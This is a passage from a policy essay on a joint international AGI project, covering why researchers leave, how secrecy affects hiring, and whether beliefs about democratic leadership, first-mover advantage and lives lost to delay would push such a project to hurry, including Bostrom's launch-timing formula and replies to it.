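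Rewarding safety findings is harder because the best result of a safety test is often that nothing is wrong, and that wins little credit. Some psychology journals now accept studies before anyone knows the results. Anne Scheel and colleagues reported in 2021 that 44 per cent of these studies confirmed their first hypothesis, compared with 96 per cent of ordinary studies. This suggests that scientists report disappointing results more readily when their credit does not depend on success. A joint project could likewise promise to promote researchers for well-designed tests, whatever the results. Paying testers for each flaw they found would give them a reason to exaggerate, and might tempt developers to leave flaws for their friends to find.

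### Researchers who leave

Some scientists would leave because the project was too cautious. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left Google in 2021 after the company declined, partly over safety concerns, to release a chatbot they had built. They founded Character.AI, which released its own chatbots the next year, so Google's caution had delayed its own product without keeping such chatbots from the public. Families later sued Character.AI, alleging that its chatbots had harmed their children. In 2024 Google made a licensing deal, reportedly worth $2.7 billion, that brought both men back.

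Secrecy would drive other researchers away. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding back some important papers for six months, and a former researcher told it that being unable to publish ends careers. The economist Scott Stern found in 2004 that biologists leaving training accepted about 25 per cent less pay from employers that let them publish. A secret project would have to pay more or offer something else. Its strongest attraction would be computing power, because a ban on outside frontier training would leave scientists who wanted to work on the largest models nowhere else to go.

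The project could also make departing staff wait before joining another developer, as DeepMind does with some staff in Britain. However, California, where several possible contractors are based, generally does not enforce such agreements. Any restriction should leave people free to explain why they left. Los Alamos forbade Rotblat to give his reason, so his colleagues heard only that he was worried about his wife in Poland, and his example could not persuade any of them. A departing AI researcher could report safety concerns to inspectors from every member state without revealing the training methods to the public.

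A ban on outside training would stop a departing researcher from starting a frontier laboratory in a member state, but a non-member could still hire that researcher. In the early 1970s the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a uranium-enrichment company set up by Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. He went home in 1975 with centrifuge designs and lists of suppliers, and Pakistan used them to build nuclear weapons. Khan wanted Pakistan to match India, which had tested a nuclear device the year before, and was not escaping a slow employer.

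## Would ideology still give the project reasons to hurry?

Some people want AI soon for ideological reasons, which neither better pay nor shared credit would change. Three beliefs recur in writing about AI: that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian states, that whoever builds the first superintelligence will determine the future, and that people will die if AI is delayed. One person can hold all three, but a merger would affect each belief differently.

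### Democracies must lead

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues for democratic leadership. In 1991 an American-led coalition defeated Iraq's army, then the fourth largest in the world, in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and Iraq lost 20,000–50,000. Aschenbrenner credits the coalition's technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, because billions of AI scientists would do decades of military research in that time.

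He considers a safety treaty with China "fanciful" because governments that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see that a lag of months could become permanent, so each would be tempted to break the treaty. He would rely instead on democracies keeping a long lead.

Aschenbrenner sees a merger as a way to win the race. In "The Project", part IV of *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that the leading laboratories will "voluntarily" merge into an American government project by 2027 or 2028, and that the government will need to "mobilize a democratic coalition to win the race with authoritarian powers". By the end of 2026, neither the merger nor the coalition existed.

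Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues for a democratic lead of 12 to 24 months over China, and estimates the present lead at several months or more. Democracies could lengthen their lead by speeding up or by slowing China, for example with tighter limits on chip exports. A project 24 months ahead could spend a year on safety and still be a year ahead. But Anthropic also says that the competition has no finish line. If so, members could never safely stop defending their lead, and they could always find a reason not to spend all of it on safety.

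MacAskill prefers a coalition of democracies for other reasons. Forethought argues that democracies are more likely than authoritarian states to reflect on moral questions and to compromise. It adds that a coalition is less likely than a single democracy to become a dictatorship, because each member fears losing power to the others and few democratic leaders want to be dictators.

The treaty's stated aim is to benefit "all humanity". The treaty does not mention democracy, but it defines beneficial AGI partly as AGI that helps to protect individual rights. China could join as an ordinary member only by accepting that phrase, and would probably interpret it differently. If China were a founder, the members would probably have to drop the phrase or leave it vague. ITER, the fusion reactor, has both democratic and authoritarian members, but its purpose is purely technical.

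Even if the charter dropped the belief, members' parliaments would still hold it and could refuse to pay for a project that strengthened Beijing. Amodei might also object. He wrote in January 2026 that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The Decoder reports that he wants democracies to use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", though not in ways that make democracies resemble their adversaries. Beijing would have little reason to trust a coalition with that aim.

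*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects that authoritarian rule is internal to a country and does not make it a threat to others. This is a fair reply to anyone who infers China's foreign policy from its surveillance of its own citizens, but it doesn't answer the worry about Taiwan, which China claims and has not ruled out taking by force. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that describing AI as a struggle for national survival makes the dangerous race more likely, a criticism close to that of Rendall and colleagues.

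### The first builder fixes the future

Dictators rely on people who can refuse orders. Aschenbrenner argues that robotic soldiers and police, programmed to obey one leader, would remove this limit and could make a dictatorship permanent. On this view, the person who controls the first superintelligence might decide how everyone lives from then on.

Ideology would more plausibly give the project reasons to hurry if progress suddenly sped up. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* reports the philosopher's argument that a laboratory a year behind stays about a year behind while progress is steady. But if AI systems begin to improve themselves quickly, the first laboratory to reach that point could end up many effective years ahead. If each new model took three to six months to train, a laboratory with a six-month lead would complete only one or two rounds of improvement before its rival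 started. The lead would grow much more if systems could improve without a full training run.

People who hold this belief want the right person in charge but disagree about who that is. Aschenbrenner fears that the chief executives of private companies could use superintelligence to overthrow the US government, so he wants the government in command. Amodei also lists AI companies among the dangers, just after authoritarian governments. OpenAI's founders argued over the same question in 2017.

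A merger would leave only one builder, which would end the contest to be first but make control of that builder more valuable. Members would fight over what the project is for, who appoints its director and what values the staff train the model to follow. The two-thirds vote that MacAskill's treaty requires on those values would make it harder for one faction to impose its own, but also harder to correct mistakes.

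A fight over whose values the AI will have could make the project hurry. Suppose a government controls the project now but has an even chance of losing control next year. A launch today carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, and waiting a year would cut that to 10 per cent. The government values a successful launch at 100 if the AI has the government's values, at 50 if it has its opponents' values, and a catastrophe at 0. Launching now is worth 80 to the government. Waiting is worth 90 per cent of 75, or 67.5, so it launches. Its opponents would prefer to wait, because waiting raises the project's expected value to them from 40 to 67.5. The government's dislike of its opponents' success has the same effect as enmity between rival teams in the race models.

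The government in this example would wait if it valued its opponents' version at about 78 or more. It might value that version so highly if it expected to be able to change the AI's values later, so a charter open to revision would weaken this reason to hurry. MacAskill's treaty is deliberately temporary, and its members would agree on permanent arrangements within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. Intelsat also began with temporary agreements. The permanent ones, which took effect in 1973, limited any member to 40 per cent of the votes, so the United States accepted less power over a system it had led.

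People who think the first superintelligence permanently determines the future will see reopening the model's values five years after AGI as far too late. A stronger rule would let members reopen them before each major training run. Members would then have to agree quickly, and Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes political institutions as very slow.

Members could also put fewer values into the shared model, for example by agreeing only on safety limits and letting each country decide how its own version handles religion, politics or family life. Aschenbrenner himself gives a reason for this when he says he does not know what the right values are and trusts experimentation, competition and error correction to find them. A single project would leave less room for all three unless its charter protected them, although he expects private companies to develop civilian uses once the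 most dangerous period has passed.

### Delay costs lives

Some people would hurry even if they trusted every developer equally. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". Other accelerationists, people who want technology to advance as fast as possible, add that advanced AI is inevitable. A merger would weaken the inevitability argument, which assumes that somebody else will build what a cautious developer does not, but the argument about saving lives would remain because people would still die of disease and old age.

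Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) gives the most careful version of that claim. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and a well-behaved superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He counts only the interests of people alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting view.

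His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence permanently gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. A launch that kills everyone with probability x therefore raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, or when x is below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

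A government could also wait while researchers make the system safer. Bostrom's formula for the best waiting time in years is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk of catastrophe if launch happened today, and r is the rate at which safety research reduces it. The yearly death rate is m₀ before a successful launch (2.5 per cent) and m₁ afterwards (0.07 per cent). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. The formula gives these waits:

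| Risk if launched today | Research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

The waits are mostly short, but the risks at launch are high. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, then under the formula, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 19 per cent, however high it was at the start.

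Bostrom's death rate overstates the harm of short delays. He gets 2.5 per cent by dividing one by 40 years, as if people of all ages were equally likely to die each year. But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75 per cent of the world's population a year. With that figure, the project would wait until the risk fell to about 6 per cent. The correction matters less for long delays, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age.

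Even with Bostrom's own figure, saving lives is a weak reason to hurry compared with rivalry. In Gan's terms, it is a hurdle of about 0.2 per cent a month, against 8.3 per cent for three racing laboratories. A 3 per cent discount rate and a much better quality of life after AGI would raise it to at most 0.5 per cent. A director who thought that each month's delay lost 1 per cent of AI's value through deaths alone would overestimate the loss several times over.

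In a longer model, Bostrom separates the years before AGI exists from any pause between building it and using it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest in the first weeks or months after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system, and to slow after about a year. So he recommends moving quickly to AGI and then pausing for months or a few years ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). In one case where AGI would otherwise take five years, the best launch date is 1.3 years away. MacAskill's plan is similar, with very large training runs first and the power to stop later.

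A joint project would make that pause easier, because no competitor could use it to catch up. Bostrom worries that the pause might never end. He imagines a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water, and suggests that a single international body with broad control over timing could keep postponing the launch in the same way. Competition would normally prevent this. Members who shared his worry might therefore demand a launch deadline in the charter, which would give the project a reason to hurry even without an outside rival.

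Members would also disagree about when to launch. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor should want an earlier launch than the young and comfortable. Under his formula, if research removes a tenth of the risk each year, someone with ten years left would launch at a risk of 48 per cent, while someone with 60 years left would wait until it fell to 13 per cent. Heads of government are usually older than most of their citizens. Binder (2021) warns in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that selfish people who value their own survival should accept larger gambles than would be best for humanity.

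### Replies to Bostrom

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, which were central to his earlier work. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made human extinction less likely. In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had planned to include that perspective but left it for later work that "might never get done". The omission matters more than any of Bostrom's numbers, because extinction would also prevent all later lives.

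Haggstrom also doubts that ordinary people would trade a large risk of death in 2030 for a chance of living to 1,000. Bostrom partly allows for this by giving extra years less value the longer someone has already lived, which makes the best waits somewhat longer. But Haggstrom's main complaint is that, unlike a patient who agrees to surgery, the people whom a launch would put at risk have not been asked. He wants the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population, and MacAskill's nine founding states contain only about 9 per cent of it.

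Haggstrom accuses Bostrom of offering a narrow calculation that others will use as a general argument for speed. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that he does not claim the person-affecting view is correct on its own, only that it may be one part of a fuller view. That position seems reasonable for a philosopher, but a minister who wants to launch could easily quote the 97 per cent figure without the qualification.

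### How common are these beliefs?

No published survey seems to have asked frontier developers or government officials about these beliefs directly. The closest is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, for which Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. When asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, about 38 per cent chose a faster pace and 35 per cent a slower one. About 73 per cent had substantial or extreme concern about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their people. But few of these researchers worked at frontier companies, and someone can worry about dictators using AI without wanting democracies to race them.

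Documents show more about what the people in charge believe. Anthropic's published policy holds that democracies must lead, and American officials constantly talk of beating China, though more often in the name of the United States than of democracy. Fewer leaders clearly believe that whoever builds advanced AI first will determine the future. Trump's claim that the winner takes everything comes close, but Anthropic denies that the race has a finish line. Amodei has publicly argued that faster progress would save lives. This belief is the hardest of the three to trace in official decisions, because a government seeking cures would fund the same data centres as one seeking growth.

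### What evidence of danger would change

Someone who accepts Bostrom's model should be willing to wait much longer if new evidence raises the estimated risk. If safety research removes a tenth of the risk each year and tests raise the estimate from 20 to 50 per cent, the best delay grows from eight months to more than nine years. Better medicine developed without superintelligence would make waiting less harmful, because fewer people would die in the meantime. The project could therefore use its existing models to research ageing and disease before training stronger ones.

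Evidence of danger may do less to slow down people who want democracies to lead. Ord thinks that visible dangers in existing systems could persuade the United States and China not to build superintelligence. Aschenbrenner thinks the same evidence would show both governments how powerful AI is and make them race harder. Which of them is right may depend on what the tests find. If they show that nobody could control a superintelligence, being first would be much less attractive. If they show that only a careful developer could control one, each government would have another reason to make sure it was that developer.
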